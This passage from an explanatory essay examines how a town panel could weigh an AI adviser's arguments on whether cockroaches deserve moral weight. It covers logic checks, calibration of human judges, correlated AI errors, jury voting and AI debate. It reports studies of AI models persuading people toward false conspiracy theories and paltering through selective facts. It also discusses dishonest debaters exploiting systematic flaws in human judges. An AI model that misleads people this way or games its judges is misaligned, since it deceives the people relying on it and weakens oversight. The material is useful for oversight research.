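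*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes a related limit. The authors used a logic program to check whether moral dilemmas taken from classic novels forced a choice between two duties, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. But the program checked a simplified encoding of each dilemma, not the story itself, and the encoding could not express that one duty outweighs another. The panel's question is about weight, so its encoding would need to express something like this. The panel could look for translation errors by having two people formalise the argument separately. If their lists of premises differ, the original wording was probably ambiguous.

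Even with a perfect translation, the residents couldn't use the check to decide which contract to choose, because valid arguments are easy to write. "The city should choose the cheapest treatment; the poison is the cheapest; so the city should choose the poison" would also pass. A capable AI can produce a valid argument for either side, so passing the check is almost no evidence for the conclusion. But the residents do get a complete list of the premises they would have to believe to accept the conclusion on the basis of that argument.

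A computer can also check whether an adviser's answers to different questions contradict each other. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes a study that gave AI models three moral questions about each scenario, translated their answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. Like the reworded questions described earlier, this can show that an adviser has made a mistake before anyone has located it.

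### Allowing only accurate claims

Another approach is to restrict what the adviser may say. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, GPT-4o changed people's beliefs about as much when it argued for a conspiracy theory as when it argued against one. In a third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" for whichever side it argued. An automated fact-checker again scored its claims from 0 to 100.

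| | Standard GPT-4o | GPT-4o told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of claims for the theory | 77 | 90 |
| Accuracy of claims against the theory | 89 | 91 |
| Rise in belief after arguments for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Fall in belief after arguments against the theory | 12.9 points | 11.2 points |

If we treat the theories as false, the instruction removed more than half of the persuasive effect when the adviser argued for the false side. The small drop when the adviser argued for the true side could easily be due to chance. That is a good result for one short instruction, and it makes the adviser's persuasiveness a better sign of which side is true.

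Roughly half of the reduction on the false side arose because the AI didn't really promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it began by supporting the theory and turned against it as it laid out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, which implies that it rose by about 8 points in the rest. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the AI argued for the theory, or would have done so if asked, truth had an advantage of about 3 points, which was only just statistically significant.

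The AI could still mislead by choosing which facts to mention, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. In their third experiment, the AI raised belief in the theories by 8.2 points even in the quarter of conversations that scored highest for accuracy. The entomologist's list of findings would be useful here too. The residents could also have a second copy of the adviser argue the other side under the same instruction, then look at the facts that only one copy mentioned.

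This rule would help the panel most with the factual premises. It should discourage the adviser from making up a study of insect nerves, although it can't stop the adviser from repeating an error it doesn't recognize. GPT-4o could evidently recognize many of the claims behind famous conspiracy theories as false, but an adviser may have much less evidence about whether cockroaches feel pain. A fact-checker could catch the adviser saying that all ethicists accept the moral premise, but couldn't look up whether the premise is true.

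### Having the adviser argue the opposite to other people

Testing the adviser's two opposing cases on two similar audiences is cleaner than having it argue the opposite case to the same residents the next evening, because they would already have heard the first case. Suppose the city recruits 200 people and assigns them at random to two groups. The adviser argues to one group that cockroaches deserve some weight and to the other that they deserve none, at the same length and with the same instruction to be as convincing as it can. Everyone rates their belief that cockroaches deserve weight from 0 to 100, before and after hearing the argument.

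Suppose belief rises by 12 points in the first group and falls by 11 in the second. The adviser can then move people about equally far in either direction, so a resident who heard only the first case and moved 12 points has learned that the adviser is skilled but very little about cockroaches. If belief instead falls by only 3 points in the second group, something besides skill made one side easier to argue to these people, because the same adviser made both cases.

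Costello and colleagues' first two experiments were in effect tests of this kind. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.7 points and lowered it by 12.1. Many of the theories were surely false, so similar shifts don't show that the two sides have equally good evidence. In the third experiment, the shifts were 4.8 and 11.2 points, with the larger one towards the truth. This suggests that the panel should limit the adviser to accurate claims before comparing its effects.

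A gap can also come from where the audience starts. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who start at 20 have 80 points of room to rise and only 20 to fall. A rise of 12 and a fall of 3 would each use up 15 percent of that room, so the gap between them might come largely from the scale. In odds, the rise would still be the larger change, so the result depends partly on how the city measures it.

Familiarity may also matter. Most people have already heard the case for not worrying about cockroaches, so it may persuade them less simply because it isn't new.

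People's general outlook also matters. In all three conspiracy experiments, arguments against a theory worked less well, relative to arguments for it, on people more inclined to believe in conspiracies generally. Similarly, the same two arguments might produce opposite gaps among animal lovers and pest controllers.

The adviser may also have argued one side less fully than the other. GPT-4o sometimes abandoned the conspiracy theories it was told to promote, and models tend to argue better for the side they judge correct. Someone should read the conversations to check whether the adviser argued its assigned side. Even if it did, a gap between the two sides might reflect the model's judgment rather than the truth.

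The city can test some of these explanations by repeating the experiment with people who start at 80 instead of 20. If the same side still moves people further, the scale and their starting opinions are less likely to be the cause. If the other side now moves people further, they probably are. But this won't remove a bias that every available audience shares, such as a possible bias toward humans over cockroaches.

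The panel is also too small to run the test on itself. If individual shifts typically differ from the average by about 20 points, the average shifts of two groups of six would differ by nine points or more by chance about four times in ten. With 100 people in each group, this would happen less than one time in 500.

### Whether a consistent adviser is a sound one

Testing the adviser with the reworded and reordered questions described earlier would be cheaper, because it needs no audience. A developer could train a model to answer them consistently, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' results suggest that this wouldn't necessarily improve its moral judgments.

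They trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about the dilemmas from novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight competing answers based on an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of answers in both orders and judged which was better argued. The training rewarded the winning answers. They hoped that a model that learned to argue well would also learn to judge well.

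The model's judgments of arguments matched people's fairly well. On arguments written by people, when its verdict was the same whichever argument came first, it chose the one people preferred 93 percent of the time if their preference was strong, and 55 percent of the time if they were nearly evenly split. The reward was therefore a rough proxy for how good an argument seems to human readers. The researchers then tested the model on questions it hadn't trained on.

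| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options were reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and decisive. It used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less. But it was no better at resisting the storyteller's point of view, it accepted users' assumptions more readily, and it got slightly worse at the fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the premise in the question because it is the easiest one available.

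The contrast was even sharper when the untrained model was given four worked examples. Its verdicts changed with the order of the options only 2.1 percent of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of cases.

The experiment used one small model, trained once in each version, and choosing the moral of a fable is a narrow test of moral judgment. A larger model or a different judge might do better. But it is unusually close to the panel's problem, because it rewarded arguments for seeming good and then checked whether the judgments improved.

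An adviser can be consistent and still be wrong. The residents would learn more by putting a doubtful assumption into the question. One of them could ask, "Since insects are only machines, which contract is better value?" and see whether the adviser challenges the claim about insects before comparing the contracts.

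## Calibrating judges and combining their verdicts

The residents can test both their adviser and themselves. If a resident knew how often she accepts an AI's arguments when they are right and when they are wrong, she could work out how much her verdict on a new argument should count. The panel could then combine its members' verdicts, although twelve verdicts may be little more informative than one.

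### Testing a judge

The test uses questions whose answers the testers know and the residents don't. An AI argues as convincingly as it can for the right answer to half of the questions and for a wrong answer to the rest. After each argument, each resident says whether she accepts its conclusion and how confident she is.

Testers should count wrong answers accepted separately from right answers rejected, because a judge may make one mistake much more often than the other. Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges and found that in 14 of 20 combinations of models and procedure, at least 70 percent of the errors were wrong solutions accepted. *Can we trust the judge*, a forum post, proposes applying signal detection theory to people who judge AI debates. Psychologists use it to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes.

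The table shows why this matters, using two invented residents who are each right 60 percent of the time. The last two columns give the probability that someone who starts at 20 percent should assign after learning the resident's verdict.

| Resident | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |
| Ben | 40% | 20% | 33% | 16% |

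Ben's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 40/20, or 2, while Ana's is only 80/60, or 1.33, because she says yes most of the time. For the same reason, her "no" is more informative than his.

A short test can't measure this well. If Ana heard 40 arguments, her true ratio could plausibly be from 0.9 to 2.0. With 400 arguments, the range would narrow to about 1.2 to 1.5, but few residents would sit through that many. The city might have to pool everyone's answers and give all residents the same score. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that human judges differed less from one another after debates than after consultancies. A pooled score should therefore fit individuals better if the panel hears debates.

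Khan and colleagues also gave judges a Brier score, which penalises misplaced confidence. The penalty is the squared difference between the probability a judge gives her answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A judge who says "90 percent" gets a penalty of 0.01 when she is right and 0.81 when she is wrong. If she is right only 60 percent of the time, her average penalty is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying "50 percent".

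### How much a judge's confidence adds

In their 2026 debate experiments, Carro and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The table converts the results to likelihood ratios, again assuming that judges are equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is true. The last row follows from the other two.

| Judgments after a debate | Share of total | Right | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
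|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 61.3% | 1.6 | 28% |
| Confidence of 85 or more | 27.6% | 75.0% | 3.0 | 43% |
| Confidence below 85 | 72.4% | about 56% | about 1.3 | 24% |

A confident verdict therefore deserves considerably more weight than a hesitant one. But even the most confident people were wrong a quarter of the time, so a resident who feels 90 percent sure should not assume a 90 percent chance of being right. There were only about 60 of these confident judgments, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 84 percent, which gives ratios from 1.7 to 5.3.

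The score also applies only to the procedure that produced it. People who questioned a single AI became no more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Among people who read a debate, it rose only from 58 to 68. If a resident is 85 percent sure after an evening with the adviser, the ratio of 3 doesn't apply, because one-sided persuasion may have produced that confidence.

Highly confident people were wrong even more often on the tricky questions that Jones and colleagues used, so a city that tested its residents on easier questions would overestimate how well they judge hard ones.

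### Carrying a score over to moral questions

The method is weakest where it moves from factual questions to moral ones. Disputed moral questions have no answer key, so the panel would have to assume that residents who can tell good arguments from bad ones about supersonic aircraft can also do so about how much a small chance of suffering matters. They may not be able to, because they can remember Concorde when judging a claim about aircraft but have no similar fact to check a moral premise against.

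Even a score from moral questions might not carry over to debates, because skilled debaters influence which questions come up. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters would lead them to. Even if people were wrong about only 1 in 100 ordinary moral questions, a debater could steer the dispute to that one. A commenter asked how anyone could measure such an error rate without knowing the right answers. One reply was that larger, more expert teams with more time can produce better answers for comparison. In ethics, this assumes that extra time and expertise bring people closer to the truth, as Lohmar argued they do for philosophers.

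Residents can allow for this doubt by discounting the score. Suppose Ana is right 75 percent of the time about facts, which gives her verdict a ratio of 3. She thinks her moral verdicts are equally likely to be just as accurate or no better than coin tosses. She should then expect them to be right 62.5 percent of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.67. Her verdict would move someone from 20 percent to 29 percent instead of to 43 percent.

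#### Testing on premises and planted errors

The city could reduce this doubt by testing residents on questions closer to the one they face. For the factual premises, an entomologist could write questions that research on insects has settled, such as how an injured cockroach behaves. The residents' scores would be a fairly direct measure of how well they judge similar claims in the adviser's argument. The scores would be a less reliable guide to how well they judge the claim that cockroaches may suffer, since the evidence doesn't settle that.

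To test how well people judge moral reasoning, testers could collect moral arguments and plant an error in half of them. For example, an argument might use "a real chance" in two senses, or apply a principle to cockroaches but not to shrimps. Testers would know which arguments contain a planted error without having to know whether the conclusions are true. If a resident passes 70 percent of the clean arguments and 30 percent of the flawed ones, her approval has a likelihood ratio of 2.33 as evidence that an argument is free of such errors. Testers should plant errors in arguments for both sides, because people may look harder for faults in arguments whose conclusions they dislike.

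This test measures how well people notice bad reasoning, not whether they can recognise a true moral premise. It may also be too easy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that training can concentrate an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. To make the test harder, testers could have an AI plant the errors and keep the ones that most people miss.

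The city could also compare residents' scores on the two tests. If those who judge facts well also catch more planted errors, they may have a general skill that extends to moral premises. If the scores are unrelated, the panel has little reason to apply a resident's factual score to moral premises.

### When a second opinion counts

If Ana and Ben both accept the adviser's conclusion, their agreement may be stronger evidence than either verdict alone. Goldman worked out when it is. The chance that both say yes equals the chance that Ana says yes times the chance that Ben says yes given that she does. Working this out for a true claim and for a false one, then dividing, gives:

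ratio for both = Ana's ratio × (chance Ben agrees with Ana's "yes" if the claim is true ÷ chance he agrees with it if the claim is false)

Ben's opinion adds something only if the part in brackets is more than 1, which means he is more likely to agree with Ana when she is right than when she is wrong. If he always copies her, both chances are 100 percent and his opinion adds nothing. It also adds nothing if he agrees with her 80 percent of the time whether or not she is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

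Suppose instead that Ana and Ben each accept 60 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones. Ana's "yes" has a ratio of 1.5 and raises someone's belief that the claim is true from 20 percent to 27 percent. If Ben judges independently, his "yes" brings the combined ratio to 2.25 and the belief to 36 percent. If he copies her half the time and judges for himself otherwise, he agrees with her "yes" 80 percent of the time when the claim is true and 70 percent when it is false. His "yes" then brings the combined ratio to only 1.71 and the belief to 30 percent.

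Goldman describes two ways people can be at least partly independent. Ben might have his own evidence, such as having watched cockroaches die in a treated kitchen. Or he might listen to Ana's reasons, think of objections she had missed, and agree only after answering them.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts as independent until we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person. His caution seems right for AI models, which learn from much of the same writing.

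#### Ten copies of one model

If ten copies of an adviser answer identically, nine of the answers add nothing. When a model's answers vary between attempts, repeating the question shows which answer it gives most often, but can't correct a mistake that the model tends to make. The invented honest adviser's choice of side has a ratio of 4. Someone who treated ten copies as independent would multiply ten 4s together and get a ratio of more than a million. The correct ratio can't exceed 4, however often the panel asks.

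#### Several models from different companies

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 people gave. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent.

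The models made many of the same mistakes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. Kohli used a standard formula to convert this into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

If the average correlation stayed the same, an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Giving more weight to the more accurate models raised the panel's accuracy by 0.2 points. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since each of the three most similar pairs combined models from two companies.

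Agreement among the models was still informative. They were right on 90.9 percent of the questions on which they all agreed, compared with 63.1 percent of the others. But their 9.1 percent error rate when they all agreed is far higher than the 0.02 percent Kohli calculates for independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of people were about twice as independent as the AI panels.

More accurate models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance.

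*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. It suggests that shared training data and similar tuning on human feedback may be partly responsible. However, this measure can make forecasters look more alike than they are. Two forecasters who always said "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would make the same error on every question.

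None of these experiments tested moral questions, but the suggested causes would apply to them too. If models from three companies all return the verdict that cockroaches deserve some moral weight, their agreement should count as somewhat more than one opinion but much less than three.

#### People who read the same text

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if jurors are each right more than half the time and judge independently, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) argues that real jurors are rarely independent in this way because they all judge the same evidence. A larger jury gives a better idea of which verdict the evidence suggests, but the evidence may be misleading.

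The residents are in this position if they all read the adviser's text. Suppose the adviser's texts convince most readers as often as the invented adviser won its arguments earlier, which was nearly always, whether it was right or wrong. If eleven of the twelve residents accept the conclusion, the city can be fairly sure that the text is convincing. But a convincing text has a ratio of only 1.06, and adding a thousand more readers couldn't raise it.

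The city would do better to give residents different evidence. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries* describes a computer model in which diversity helps juries when subgroups have different information, or when diversity stops jurors from going over the same points. Four residents could read the adviser's debate, four could read one between another company's models, and four could question the entomologist. If all three groups separately reached the same verdict, that would be stronger evidence than agreement among twelve people who had read the same text.

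### Whether to vote or talk it over

Carro and colleagues tested groups of human judges as well as individuals. To test voting, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have decided. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups were right 45.8 percent of the time before the debate and 65.3 percent afterwards. The second figure gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which would raise a resident's probability estimate from 20 percent to 32 percent.

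Both of these figures come from weighted votes, so they are stronger evidence that debate helped than that voting did. After a debate, individuals in an overlapping sample were right 61.3 percent of the time, and groups that used simple majority voting were right 62.5 percent of the time. Weighting votes by confidence produced a net gain of two correct verdicts among the 72 groups. Weighting is a sensible rule, but the experiment is too small to show that it works better than a simple vote.

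Discussing the debate with other people did not make judges more accurate. After the debate, the researchers put some participants in chat rooms with other judges for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed the debate with two AI models went from 54.3 to 57.1 percent accuracy, which could easily be chance. Residents who want to talk about a debate should therefore write down their verdict and confidence first, because talking may make them surer without making them more accurate.

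Discussion could do more harm in panels of AI judges. The researchers told some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. The table shows how often judges who were in the minority after the debate switched to the majority's side during the discussion.

| Panel | Minority judges who were right | Minority judges who were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
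| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical judges, those who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong, even though in panels of three they had been more confident. In diverse panels, the judges who were wrong gave way more often, though this difference was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. When the researchers required three identical judges to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent.

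The diverse judges had different underlying models and different invented backgrounds, such as religion and political party, so we can't tell which difference helped. The judges with false beliefs may also have followed their instructions more rigidly. But the results are a good reason not to let several copies of one AI talk until they agree and then report a unanimous verdict.

### Mistakes that judges share

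Voting works best against mistakes that differ from judge to judge. If one resident misses a sentence because she is tired, the others may have noticed it. But adding residents would not correct a false intuition they all share. Most people find cockroaches disgusting, and if disgust distorts their moral judgment, it probably does so in the same direction. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 29 percent of judges' mistakes in debates involved a dishonest debater appealing to a false intuition. In 25 percent, the judge had stopped the debate after one round, which the city could prevent by requiring more rounds.

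Theorists worry that a debater may learn to exploit such mistakes. In 2019, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* raised the possibility that a debater could find a "bug" in the human judge. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

Suppose each of three judges always gets a fixed 5 percent of questions wrong. If all three get the same questions wrong, the majority verdict is also wrong on 5 percent. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 0.7 percent. But a skilled debater would look for those questions, so a jury that does well on average could still be easy to exploit.

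*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* offers a different remedy. One debater argues for a claim, and its opponent may overrule the human judge's answers on a small share of questions. The arguer wins only if its case still holds whichever answers the opponent overrules. Like Li and colleagues' procedure, this suits claims that rest on many separate findings. It would not help with the moral premise, because the opponent could defeat the adviser's case by overruling the judge's answer on that premise alone.

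### Whether moral disagreement is error

Averaging makes sense if the residents are trying to estimate the same thing. When they disagree about how many days the poison takes to kill, some of them are wrong, and the average of independent guesses will probably be closer than a typical guess. When they disagree about morality, they may not be estimating the same thing. Suppose Ana thinks a creature deserves moral weight if the chance that it can suffer is at least 1 in 1,000, and Ben thinks the chance must be at least 1 in 10. The ordinary average of these thresholds is about 1 in 20, and the geometric average is 1 in 100. Neither Ana nor Ben believes either figure is the right threshold, and their views give no reason to choose one average over the other.

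Some of their disagreement may still be error. If Ben gives a different threshold when someone rewords the question, he hasn't settled on a view, and averaging his own answers could help. If he changes his mind after learning how injured cockroaches behave, he and Ana were partly disagreeing about facts. But if they know the same facts, have considered the same cases and neither changes their answer, the remaining difference looks more like one of values.

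If there are objective moral facts, Ana or Ben may still be mistaken. A majority vote would be evidence of which one is mistaken only if residents were more likely to accept the moral premise when it is true than when it is false, and no test with an answer key can establish this. If the right answer for Ana is instead what she would accept on reflection, Ben's verdict is evidence of that answer only to the extent that he shares her values.

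The city still has to choose a contract, and a vote can be a fair way to decide even if it isn't evidence of the truth. Recording separate votes on the factual and moral premises would help show what the panel disagreed about. But the city should decide beforehand whether the votes on the premises or the vote on the conclusion will count, because they can conflict. Suppose four residents accept both premises, four accept only the factual one and four accept only the moral one. Eight of the twelve then accept each premise, but only four accept both, so the panel would accept each of the adviser's premises and reject the conclusion.
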